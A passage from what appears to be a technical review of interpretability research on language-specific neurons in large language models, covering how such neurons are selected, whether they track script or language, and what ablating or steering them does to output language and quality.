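In a second test, Verma and colleagues shuffled the words of each sentence and selected the units again. Shuffling keeps the script and nearly all the tokens but destroys the syntax. Similarity between the two selections averaged about 0.60 and often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and Russian. It was lower for several Latin-script languages, mainly among SAE features. Verma and colleagues infer that the units respond more to tokens and characters than to word order.

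This result was likely from the start because of how LAPE selects neurons. Its threshold excludes most neurons that track a particular construction, because few constructions cover half of a language's tokens. The remaining neurons have a high average activation rate, which word order hardly affects. Chinese, Japanese and Thai also don't put spaces between words, so a program that splits sentences at spaces would have left text in those languages almost unchanged. Korean and Russian use spaces, so the lack of spaces can't explain all of the stability.

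The figure of 0.60 gives a rough idea of the missing baseline, since selecting again with almost the same tokens replaces a good part of each set. The romanization results are still well below 0.60.

### Ablating the neurons of one script

To find out what the selected neurons do, Verma and colleagues divided them into those selected in both scripts and those selected only in the native condition. While a model processed Hindi, they replaced the neurons' activations with their averages on English text, and while it processed English, they used the averages on Hindi text. The table gives perplexity after the replacement divided by perplexity before it, on 100 sentences per language.

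| Text and neurons | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, both conditions | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| English, native only | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
| Hindi, both conditions | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| Hindi, native only | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |

Many of the model's continuations switched from Hindi to fluent English, which is much easier for the model to predict, so the perplexity ratio of 0.31 does not indicate much better Hindi, as it normally would. In Llama 3 8B, the same intervention raised perplexity almost eightfold, which Verma and colleagues attribute to continuations that switched to other languages, such as Bengali.

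The explanation works only if perplexity was measured on text that the model wrote itself, because a model that has begun to favour English would do worse on fixed Hindi sentences. The absolute values are also puzzlingly high. An English ratio of 1.50 and the reported rise of 1,177 imply that the smallest model had a perplexity of about 2,350 before any ablation, while ordinary English prose usually gives a value in the tens. The ratios are therefore better evidence that the ablation changed the output than of how much damage it did.

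For the shuffling test, the researchers set the neurons to zero instead. The first number in each cell is for neurons selected with both word orders, and the second is for neurons selected only with the original order.

| Text | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.12 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.83 | 3.05 / 0.80 |
| Hindi | 2.79 / 1.08 | 4.35 / 0.86 | 1.11 / 0.40 |
| French | 1.12 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 1.55 / 1.26 |
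| Chinese | 1.22 / 0.94 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 0.84 / 0.08 |

In the Llama models, ablating random neurons left perplexity within about 6% of its original value, so the effects on Hindi and Chinese are clear. In Gemma, the ratios for random neurons ranged from 0.15 to 3.15, and most of Gemma's results fall within that range.

Verma and colleagues conclude that the neurons that matter most for generation are those that persist when the surface form of the text changes. The shuffling results for Hindi and Chinese in the Llama models support this conclusion, but the romanization results in the same models contradict it. In the romanization tests, neurons common to both scripts had small effects, while Hindi neurons selected only in Devanagari had very large ones. Verma and colleagues acknowledge this in the appendix, where they call the script-related neurons the most important.

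The text the models wrote after the shuffling ablation is more informative than the ratios. Llama 3.2 1B began to mix scripts inside single words, for example writing the middle of the Hindi word for "tenants" in Latin letters. Random ablations didn't cause this. The model still chose a suitable word but failed to spell it correctly, which suggests that the neurons help keep the output in one script.

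Models sometimes make similar mistakes without any ablation. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) reports that several models writing in Urdu put parts of words, such as the word for "dogs", in Devanagari. DeepSeek's model also inserted Chinese and Russian words that had the right meaning for their sentences, including the Chinese for "serious" and the Russian for "sincerity". A model can evidently choose the right word or concept but write it in the wrong script.

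### Whether the models understand romanized text

Verma and colleagues argue that the larger models can read romanized Hindi, so an inability to read it would not explain low overlap in those models. They had the models translate into English after eight examples and scored the results with BERTScore, which compares a translation with a reference by the similarity of their word vectors. The table gives scores for native-script text before the slash and for romanized text after it.

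| Language | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 / 0.42 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.58 / 0.14 | 0.72 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.53 |
| Urdu | 0.47 / 0.07 | 0.68 / 0.19 | 0.73 / 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.54 / 0.08 | 0.67 / 0.14 | 0.71 / 0.19 |

The reply is convincing for Russian. Both larger models translate romanized Russian nearly as well as Cyrillic, so poor understanding is unlikely to explain the low overlap in Russian. The reply is much weaker for Urdu and Japanese, because even the best model fails on most of the romanized text.

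Average overlap also rose from about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B to about 0.25 in Llama 3 8B, as translation from romanized text improved. For sets of equal size, this means the share of neurons they have in common rose from about 20% to 40%. The increase suggests that part of the separation between scripts comes from limited training or size, and that still larger models might show more overlap. Verma and colleagues instead regard the separation as a lasting trait of these models.

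### A Persian model that has "Japanese" neurons

In *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati took ParsBERT, an encoder trained only on Persian, and ran 1,000 parallel sentences in eight other languages through it. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of each layer's output, not feed-forward neurons. Although the model had not learned these languages, LAPE selected many neurons for Japanese and a few for Arabic, Hindi and Russian.

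English, French, German and Turkish, the four languages with no units of their own, are also the four that use the Latin alphabet. A unit active on 70% of the tokens in all four and 2% elsewhere scores 1.51, while one equally active on Japanese alone scores 0.77. Because LAPE selects units with low scores, ParsBERT could have many units for Latin letters without LAPE assigning any of them to English. Arabic may have few units of its own because it shares most of its letters with Persian.

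But Hindi and Russian also have scripts that no other language in the comparison uses, and they received far fewer units than Japanese. The researchers suggest that a tokenizer built for Persian shares hardly any fragments with Japanese. This type of tokenizer also substitutes a single placeholder for any word it can't build from its fragments. If this happened to much of the Japanese text, the "Japanese" units may respond mainly to the placeholder. Counting the placeholders in each language would be an easy way to check this.

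### Programming languages, which share an alphabet

Programming languages such as Java, Python and Rust are written in the same script. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* applied LAPE to eleven programming languages and English, selected about 400 neurons for each language and set their activations to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing one language's neurons mostly harmed performance in that language and had little effect on the others. A model can therefore have language-associated neurons even when the languages share a script.

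Languages were harder to separate when they had more in common. As the researchers ablated larger sets of neurons, the damage to C# and Java stood out less from the damage to other languages. Their representations are also the most similar to those of the other languages, and they share keywords such as "if", "for", "while" and "return" with many of them. This is consistent with the neurons tracking frequent tokens, but C# and Java also share a way of organizing programs, so their neurons may reflect structure as well.

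In CodeLlama 7B, whose later training focused mainly on code, English was the only language clearly harmed more than the others when its neurons were ablated. Once the researchers ablated more than 12,500 neurons, ablation sometimes harmed the other languages more than the target language. The same score on the same texts gave different results in two models of similar size, so the tokens in the texts can't be the only factor. The difference probably comes from the models' training.

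### Neurons for rare tokens

Some neurons seem to specialize in rare tokens. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, held each neuron in the last feed-forward block of several Pythia models at its average activation and measured how much the loss on rare tokens changed. In the 410-million-parameter model, about 1.7% of these neurons had a much larger influence than the rest, which emerged gradually during training. Some made rare tokens more likely and others suppressed them.

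A related paper, *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), reports that such neurons are largely inactive on common tokens. LAPE could therefore misclassify them as language-specific if one language's text consisted mostly of rare tokens. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) found no consistent clustering among the neurons and no attention heads dedicated to them, so removing a single group would not exclude them from a selection of language-specific neurons.

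It is unknown whether the neurons selected as language-specific include these rare-token neurons. Liu and colleagues used only correctly spelled English words, so the neurons they found might not respond to rare Hindi fragments at all. Their score also measures influence on rare tokens without subtracting influence on common ones, so it may select neurons that matter for all text. Running LAPE on the same Pythia models and comparing the two lists would show how many neurons they share.

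### Controls that separate the explanations

Serbian is an especially good test of the effect of script because its speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, which correspond almost one to one. For *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) wrote 30 sentences in both scripts, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and recorded which SAE features were active on the last token in five Gemma 3 models. The sets of active features had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts, 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in one script, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts.

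This seems to contradict Verma and colleagues, but the two studies counted different things. Karne included every active feature, and most of those may represent meaning. LAPE keeps only the features that distinguish languages. The unrelated sentences are more relevant to language neurons, since whatever they share can't come from their meaning. Averaging the reported values gives these similarities:

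| Unrelated sentences | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian, same script | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Serbian, different scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Serbian and English | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

In the smallest model, changing the script lowers the similarity a little and changing the language lowers it a lot. In the largest model, only changing the language lowers it. Serbian in Latin letters is hardly closer to English than Serbian in Cyrillic is. So Gemma seems to have some features for Serbian in either script, and few that are active on all Serbian text in only one script.

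The two versions had nearly equal numbers of tokens, so length can't explain the result, but the tokens may still differ in how often they appeared in training. If the sentences ended in full stops, the last token was also the same in both scripts, which would hide features tied to letters. A useful follow-up would be to run LAPE selection on Serbian, changing the script of the Serbian text while keeping the text in the other languages the same.

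Hindi, Urdu and Marathi allow a similar comparison with natural text. Hindi and Urdu are very close in everyday speech but use different scripts, while Hindi and Marathi are different languages that both use Devanagari. A neuron for Devanagari should respond to Hindi and Marathi, and a neuron for the language common to Hindi and Urdu should respond to both of them. The test is less exact than the Serbian one because the formal vocabularies of Hindi and Urdu differ. Verma and colleagues included all three languages and report considerable overlap between languages with the same script, which favours the script explanation.

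Interventions can also separate script from language. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov and colleagues used Hindi and Arabic in their native scripts and in the Latin spelling that people actually use. In Llama 3.1 8B, they copied the outputs of five attention heads from a run on Devanagari text into a run on the same text in Latin letters. The model then answered in Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. It answered in Devanagari on 36% of them when the outputs were copied only at the first token, and on none when five random heads were used. Copying in the opposite direction switched 77% of the answers to Latin letters.

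The content of the answers stayed largely the same, and heads found with Arabic also switched the script of Russian answers. The model therefore has a mechanism for controlling script that isn't specific to one language. The experiment doesn't show how many language-associated neurons are part of that mechanism, because Gurgurov and colleagues studied attention heads and leave open whether feed-forward neurons supply the heads' signal.

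One could also remove the difference in script before training. In *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026), models trained on text in either Latin letters or a phonetic alphabet did better on later tasks than models trained on ordinary text. The gains did not track the number of tokens the languages shared. Any language-associated neurons in such models could not be detectors for Devanagari or Cyrillic, but the study did not look for language-associated neurons.

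To control for word frequency, researchers can compare tokens that were equally common in training. A Hindi neuron should be more active on Hindi tokens than on English tokens of the same frequency, while a neuron for rare tokens should respond to both alike. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used four frequency bands to study how Pythia models copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They searched three times in each band for the circuit, the set of connections that carries out the task.

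The circuits for different bands had different connections, as if the model handled rare and common tokens separately. But repeated searches within one band also gave different connections, and a circuit found in one band generally worked in the others. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method did detect a real difference in small models that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules.

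The same check would help with romanization. Finding different neurons for Devanagari and Latin text doesn't prove that a model processes them differently, but researchers could test this by ablating the neurons selected on Devanagari while the model processes romanized Hindi. The frequency explanation is harder to test, because matching frequencies requires access to the training data. Pythia's training data is public, but researchers have mostly looked for language neurons in models such as Llama, whose data is not.

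## Changing the output language by intervening on neurons

Finding neurons that are active on French text shows only that their activity correlates with French. To test whether these neurons can change the output language, researchers steer the model by setting them to their usual values on French text while it processes something else, then check whether it starts writing French. This works for many languages and models, but it is weaker evidence about the individual neurons than it seems.

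### The procedure

To make a model answer an English question in French, researchers first select French neurons with a score such as LAPE or average precision. They run French text through the model and record a typical value for each neuron, usually the mean or median. While the model answers the English question, they set each selected neuron to its recorded value at every token. A language classifier, often fastText, then identifies the language of the answer.

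There are two common ways to write the value b into a neuron with activation a:

replacement: a ← b

addition: a ← a + b

Suppose a neuron averages 0.9 on French and has the value 0.3 on some token of the English question. Replacement sets it to 0.9 and holds it there for the whole answer. Addition raises it to 1.2 on that token, and the value still varies with the context. Some versions also switch off the source language's neurons.

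### First results from 2024

Kojima and colleagues set 2,000 neurons per language to their median values and had each model write 100 texts without a prompt. The table gives the percentage of texts that fastText assigned to the target language. The last column leaves out English, which the models often wrote anyway.

| Model | Six languages, before → after | Without English, before → after |
|---|---|---|
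| XGLM 564M | 9.3 → 88.3 | 3.2 → 88.2 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3 → 92.7 | 7.4 → 93.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5 → 35.7 | 0.8 → 25.0 |

BLOOM wrote German in 86% of the texts and Japanese in 97%, although its training data officially contained neither language. Kojima and colleagues suspect that some German and Japanese text got in by accident. Llama 2 was much harder to steer, and the share of texts it wrote in the target language ranged from 7% for French to 50% for Chinese. The 2,000 neurons make up 0.15% of Llama 2, compared with 0.9% of the smallest XGLM.

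The classifier checks only the text's language, so these figures are weak evidence of its quality. In the paper's example from the smallest XGLM, steering with Spanish neurons produced a list of South American countries that names Colombia and Paraguay three times each. Forcing more neurons generally helped up to somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000, after which the text deteriorated and eventually collapsed.

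Llama 2 did better when the prompt asked it to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without naming one. Steering then raised the share of outputs in the intended language from at most 4% to between 58% and 77% on one test set. The prompt already calls for a language other than English, so the neurons only have to determine which one. In XGLM and BLOOM, the same intervention rarely produced a real translation, and XGLM tended to write the word "Deutsch" when steered with German neurons.

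When the prompt did name a language, forcing on another language's neurons seldom changed the output language. When Llama 2 was asked for Japanese with its German neurons forced on, it wrote German in only 2% of cases. Chinese neurons were the exception, switching 96% of the answers to Chinese, perhaps because Chinese and Japanese share many neurons in this model. Steering also made translations worse when the prompt named the same language. When the prompt asked for German and the German neurons were forced on, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, fell from 32.8 to 24.4.

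Llama 2 70B often answered questions in the wrong language, so Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the LAPE neurons for the question's language to their average values. GPT-4 rated the content of the answers from 1 to 10.

| Language | Right language, before → after | Content, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87% → 99% | 4.30 → 4.57 |
| French | 73% → 90% | 4.19 → 4.35 |
| Spanish | 81% → 93% | 3.51 → 4.02 |
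| Vietnamese | 60% → 97% | 3.70 → 3.57 |
| Indonesian | 40% → 99% | 4.16 → 4.28 |
| Japanese | 79% → 100% | 2.86 → 2.91 |

Most of the changes in content are too small to interpret. In the same paper, switching off random neurons changed these ratings by −0.17 to +0.26. The drop for Vietnamese is within that range, but the gain for Spanish is well outside it.

In this experiment the question was in the target language, so the model was already likely to answer in that language and steering reinforced this. Tang and colleagues give a single example of the harder case, where the prompt is in a different language from the target. They switched off the Spanish neurons, activated the Chinese ones and asked in Spanish how to manage time better. The model answered in fluent Chinese, except for the first word, which was the English "Time".

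### Adding one language and removing another

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov and colleagues tested this harder case. They asked Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages, and tried to force answers in each of the others. The table shows how often the model answered in the target language when they used the largest set of neurons (a LAPE cutoff of 5%).

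| Change to the target neurons | Target neurons only | Source neurons also switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Add their average | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Replace with their average | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| Add the difference from the other languages' average | 37.5% | 51.2% |

Switching off the source language's neurons added 10 to 14 percentage points with every method. Gurgurov and colleagues think addition works better than replacement because it preserves more of the context in the activations. Using fewer neurons was less effective, and the best method reached 42.3% at a cutoff of 1%.

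Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German were among the easier languages to force the model to answer in. Languages that probably had less training data gave inconsistent results. The content of an answer could also change with the language. When asked its name in French, the model replied in Korean that it was Kim Min-su, a common Korean name. The study did not evaluate the fluency of the forced answers, and five of its six questions can be answered in a few words.

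Gurgurov and colleagues also removed languages without adding any, switching off the neurons of one major language after another while asking the model 70 questions in English. Without its English neurons, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. When they switched off the French neurons too, the replacement language was mostly Russian, and after they removed more languages, the model turned to Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Some English, Spanish and French answers persisted throughout. The researchers describe this as a "fallback" order among languages.

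The researchers set these neurons to negative values, −1 in Llama 3.1 and −2.5 in Mistral Nemo, because setting them to zero did not have the desired effect. Both models use SiLU, whose output never falls below about −0.28. If the researchers wrote these values into the gate, as their description suggests, the neurons took values they can never have in normal operation. A neuron whose gate is usually positive would then push against its usual direction. The fallback order therefore shows which languages the model writes when the intervention pushes it away from English, rather than which ones it writes when the English neurons merely contribute nothing.

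### How far to amplify

The size of the intervention matters as much as the choice of neurons. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* compared several ways to set that size in the smallest versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs, a model family built for Southeast Asian languages. One replaced each neuron's activation with its median over sentences in the target language, and another used its highest average on any such sentence. A third used the neuron's highest value in the test sentence, which was in the source language.

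To measure success, the paper takes a factual sentence with a missing answer and computes

δ = log p(answer in the target language) − log p(answer in the source language)

An intervention succeeds if it raises δ. The first two options succeeded in 91% and 92% of cases, averaged over models and languages. The third did much worse. When the source language was Indonesian, it moved Qwen and SeaLLMs toward Tamil only 1% of the time, perhaps because Tamil neurons never reach a high value on an Indonesian sentence. Between Indonesian and Malay, even the better options usually succeeded about half the time, as expected if the push had no consistent direction. The exception was SeaLLMs, which reached 86% from Indonesian to Malay with the highest average.

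The measure is easy to satisfy. If the source answer's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.50 while the target answer's rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the intervention counts as a success, although the model would still write the source language. It would count even if the target answer's probability stayed the same and only the source answer's fell. This may explain an odd result in the paper's table for Indonesian, where setting the English neurons to *zero* shifted Gemma toward English in 100% of cases, SeaLLMs in 99% and Qwen in 84%.

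Gemma 2 2B had a perfect score for steering from Indonesian to French, but steering it toward French worked less well in the paper's translation tests, which evaluate the text the models wrote. When the prompt asked for a translation from English without naming the target language, steering with French neurons raised BLEU only from 0.8 to 9.1. Naming French in the prompt, without steering, gave 26.5. In other cases steering worked as well as an instruction. For Indonesian in Qwen2.5 7B, it raised BLEU from 1.1 to 25.0, while naming the language gave 21.3.

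Amplifying one layer at a time in Gemma 2 2B had the most effect at layer 19 of 26 and the least at layer 10. Gurgurov and colleagues similarly found that the language neurons of Llama 3.1 8B are mostly in layers 17 to 28 of 32. Both results suggest that the second half of the network largely determines the output language.

### When the model settles on a language

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, located this choice more precisely. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, such as well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They then copied the residual stream at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time.

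A copied vector could carry the content of the sentence, the output language or both. To separate the two, Qian and Scherrer also copied vectors from unrelated sentences translated in the same direction. If a vector from an unrelated sentence works equally well, its effect can't come from the content. They also used pairs in which both runs had the same target language, so any improvement had to come from the content.

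In Gemma 3 4B, copying a vector from a run that translated into English had little effect before layer 15. Copying it at layer 15 raised the output's overlap with the correct English translation by 8.0 points on a 100-point scale, and copying it at layer 16 raised the overlap by 28.5 points. At layer 16, most outputs also switched to English. A vector from an unrelated sentence had almost the same effect, with gains of 7.8 and 28.5 points. Adding the average difference between good and bad runs also worked. At these layers, the vector therefore carries a general push toward English that acts like a single direction.

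The content transferred one layer later. On a multiple-choice reading test, copying in a vector from the same question in a language the model handled well gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying in a vector from a different question gave 26%, about chance.

The last stage selects a particular language other than English. For most of these languages, the output began to switch only at layers 22 to 24, and less often. Copying from a Chinese translation switched at most 44% of outputs that should have been in Khmer. For closely related languages, the rate was only 12% for Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish and 8% for Ukrainian and Russian.

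| First layer at which copying takes effect | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| A specific other language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The order is the same in all three models, although in Llama the switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13. Only the tendency toward English comes before content here, so these results don't show that models always determine the output language before the content. Dumas and colleagues had found a similar order for Italian in Llama 2 7B, so the early stage may also include other languages that the model handles well.

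The late onset for other languages could also occur because the prompt still contains the name of the target language, which later attention layers can read again. A vector copied at layer 16 might push the output toward Chinese, then lose its effect when a later layer attends to the word "Khmer". Qian and Scherrer note that they changed only one token position, so they could have missed a signal at another.

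An early tendency toward English would also make English the easiest language to steer toward. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) found that steering toward English was easier than steering away from it in every English–Chinese and English–Spanish comparison. In Qwen3.5 9B, 82.5% of the outputs steered from Chinese to English were in the right language without heavy repetition, compared with 6.6% from English to Chinese. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction was consistently easier.

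### Many small pushes can add up to a language

Successful steering doesn't show that each selected neuron represents the target language. In a hypothetical example, forcing each of 2,000 neurons to its French value adds a vector of length 1 to the residual stream. Each vector has a component of only 0.1 in the direction that later layers treat as French, and the rest points in a random direction.

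A single neuron's push then has a cosine of 0.1 with the French direction. When all 2,000 pushes are added, the French parts sum to 200, while the random parts mostly cancel and reach a length of about 44, so the combined push has a cosine of 0.98 with the French direction. The model may therefore switch to French even though no neuron stands for French and each may mainly do something else.

The values that researchers write into the neurons also contain information about the language. Setting random neurons to their own French averages would therefore push the model partly in the same direction. A fair test of the selection method would set random neurons from the same layers to their French averages and match the size of the total push. If the model also produced French in this test, the selection method would have contributed little. Tang and colleagues used random neurons as a control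 for switching neurons off, but not for steering.

The amplification study comes closer, because it also steered with its looser set of neurons, those that are always active on a language. Steering with LAPE neurons worked better on average. With the looser set, switching the neurons off sometimes scored higher than amplifying them, which again suggests that disrupting the model can raise the score.

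Srivastav did run a random control, but for directions in the residual stream instead of neurons. He estimated one direction that separates Chinese from English and added it at a single layer of Qwen3.5 2B while the model answered in English. The share of Chinese characters rose to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same length, so the switch depends on which direction is added and not just on the size of the disturbance.

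Intervening too strongly can still make the model's answers invalid. On 200 school science questions, a moderate intervention made the model reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 80.5%, mainly because more answers had an invalid format. With a strong intervention, the model produced Chinese every time, but none of its answers were valid.

If neuron steering works by moving the model along such a direction, adding the direction itself should work about as well. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. Its score combines how often the answers are in the right language with how relevant they are, and is low if either is low. Adding the difference between two languages' average residual vectors scored 84.5 on average, and steering LAPE neurons scored 80.1. An instruction such as "Respond in German"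 scored 67.7. *CLaS-Bench* reports each steering method at its best settings, which gives steering some advantage over the instruction.

The scores for individual languages are more revealing:

| Target language | Instruction | Added direction | LAPE neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.1 | 95.9 | 98.8 |
| German | 70.6 | 95.4 | 96.5 |
| Swahili | 83.8 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Kazakh | 63.7 | 42.1 | 28.7 |
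| Georgian | 80.3 | 32.9 | 27.4 |
| Maltese | 68.7 | 15.6 | 20.8 |
| Tibetan | 33.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |

Intervening on the neurons works for the same languages as intervening on the direction, as we would expect if both act through the same signal. Both fail for Georgian and Maltese, but the model writes these languages when asked, so lack of ability can't be the main reason.

Having more neurons does not make a language easier to steer toward. In the base version of this model, the largest selection in *Language Arithmetics* contained 151 neurons for English, 5,043 for Maltese and 5,687 for Tibetan. Steering toward English may succeed partly because the source language's neurons are switched off.

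Such scores compare complete procedures, so they do not show why one scores higher than another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes this point about the benchmark's score of 42.3 for steering with SAE features. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) also intervenes on the residual stream. It overrides a small set of coordinates, identified from as few as 50 sentences, and reports better control than earlier neuron-based methods.

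### One neuron that switches the language

In at least one case, changing a single neuron is enough to switch the output language. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) describes neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3 4B. Forcing it to a carefully chosen value switched the output from English to Chinese on all 12 test prompts, and the text stayed fluent and on topic. This worked even when the prompt told the model to answer only in English. In Llama 2, intervening on 2,000 neurons per language usually failed against that kind of instruction. Arora and colleagues found no single neuron with this effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

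Ranking neurons by gradient, the usual method, would have missed this one. The gradient estimates how much a tiny change in a neuron would affect the output, and this neuron's gradient was among the lowest few percent, even though a large change to it switches the output language.

Even so, the result doesn't prove that Qwen's output language ordinarily depends on this neuron when it responds in Chinese. Forcing a neuron to a high value adds a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream, which is a form of steering along a direction. The neuron's vector may point toward Chinese even if other neurons normally supply most of that signal.

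Srivastav found that adding the language direction reliably switched Qwen3.5 2B from Chinese to English over a broad range of layers. But removing the direction in the early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters close to its original 89%, and only removal at the end of the network lowered it sharply, to 17.6%. The corresponding removal test for neuron 347 would be to ablate it while the model answers Chinese questions and see whether the answers remain in Chinese.

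## What ablating language neurons does to other languages and abilities

Ablation can test whether a model needs a set of neurons for French, and whether it also needs them for other things. Forcing the neurons to their French values can make the model write French, but doesn't answer either question. If the neurons serve only French, removing them should make the model worse at French and leave its Spanish, English and arithmetic unchanged.

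### Damage matrices

Researchers usually arrange the results in a damage matrix. Each row is a language whose neurons they ablated, each column is a language in which they then tested the model, and each cell gives the damage. The diagonal cells show how much ablating a language's neurons harms that language, and the other cells show the side effects on other languages. A row therefore shows how specific a set of neurons is to its language, and a column shows which set a language depends on most.

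Tang and colleagues zeroed the LAPE neurons of each of seven languages in Llama 2 7B and measured perplexity. Zeroing a language's neurons mostly harmed that language. The main exceptions were Chinese and Japanese, where zeroing either language's neurons also harmed the other. In Llama 2 70B, they also zeroed progressively larger sets of French neurons. Perplexity rose sharply in French and somewhat in Spanish, but changed little in the other languages.

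Their matrix gives the absolute increase in perplexity, which makes its columns hard to compare. The same rise in loss, 0.5 nats per token, would increase perplexity by 3.2 in a language that starts at 5 and by 13 in one that starts at 20.

Even when ablation harms mainly the targeted language, some of the ablated neurons may be shared with other languages. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) zeroed each language's specific neurons together with those it shares with some other languages. This harmed the language more than zeroing the specific neurons alone, but barely affected the other languages. The paper's explanation is that the shared neurons are spread over many languages. For example, if French shared a different 50 neurons with each of six languages, the ablation would remove all 300 from French but only 50 from each of the others.

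### Graded answers show wider damage

Tang and colleagues also had Llama 2 70B answer open-ended questions after each ablation, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The first row of the table gives the grades before any ablation. The other rows show how much each ablation lowered them, so a negative number means the grade rose.

| Neurons zeroed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
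|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (grade) | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.61 | 1.69 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Indonesian | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 0.06 |
| Japanese | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
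| Random | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.26 | −0.13 |

In every column, the largest drop comes from ablating that language's own neurons. But ablating the Spanish neurons lowers the French score from 4.19 to 2.57, almost as far as ablating the French neurons does (2.50). On average, ablating a language's neurons lowers its own score by 1.39 points, only 2.2 times the 0.63-point drop in each other language. Ablating random neurons makes no difference on average, so the drops in other languages are not a general effect of removing neurons.

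In three rows, another language loses more points than the target language. For example, ablating the Spanish neurons lowers the French grade by 1.62 points and the Spanish grade by 1.50. This is partly because no grade can fall below 1, and Spanish started lower. As a share of the largest possible drop, Spanish loses 60% and French 51%. By this measure, ablating the Japanese neurons also harms Japanese most, but ablating the Vietnamese neurons still harms Spanish slightly more than Vietnamese.

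The grades and the perplexity matrix come from different sizes of Llama 2, but the two measures could also disagree within a single model. To measure perplexity, researchers give the model correct French text and have it predict each next token, so one mistake doesn't affect the next prediction. When the model writes an answer, it continues from its own mistakes. If an ablation gave every token a 1% chance of derailing the answer, the loss on correct text would rise by only about 0.01, but 87% of 200-token answers would derail.

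The model also has to begin its answer in the right language, whereas in a perplexity test the French passage already shows which language to continue in. Llama 2 70B answered French questions in French only 73% of the time before ablation. If some Spanish neurons also help the model avoid answering French questions in English, zeroing them would lower its French grades with little effect on French perplexity. Checking the language of the answers after each ablation would test this.

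An answer can keep its content even when ablation disrupts its language. Tang and colleagues zeroed the model's Chinese neurons and asked it in simplified Chinese to describe reaching the summit of Everest. It wrote traditional characters, inserted an English sentence and put Latin letters inside the mountain's Chinese name, but it still described a climber who felt excited. Similarly, Verma and colleagues' ablated model chose suitable Hindi words but mixed scripts within them.

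Perplexity can also exaggerate damage. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) notes that perplexity is highly sensitive to local disruptions. If an ablation raises the loss by 10 nats per token on 5% of the tokens and leaves the other 95% unchanged, perplexity rises by 65%.

### When English suffers more than the target language

Written answers deteriorated most when Zhao and colleagues removed the neurons that PLND selects. Vicuna's average summarization score fell from 26.6 to 0.37, and Mistral 7B's from 25.8 to 0.21. The score, ROUGE-L, measures the word sequences a summary shares with a reference, so the models had practically stopped producing summaries.

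This full ablation has no English score, but Zhao and colleagues tested English after removing parts of each language's set. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with English before the slash and the average of the target languages after it.

| Part removed and test | Vicuna | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| First and last layers, mathematics | −2.3 / −4.9 | −2.0 / −8.2 |
| Middle layers, mathematics | −13.2 / −9.8 | −7.8 / −7.9 |
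| Middle layers, feed-forward only, knowledge | −0.3 / −2.0 | −0.1 / −2.4 |
| Middle layers, attention only, knowledge | −24.1 / −9.2 | −10.1 / −8.6 |

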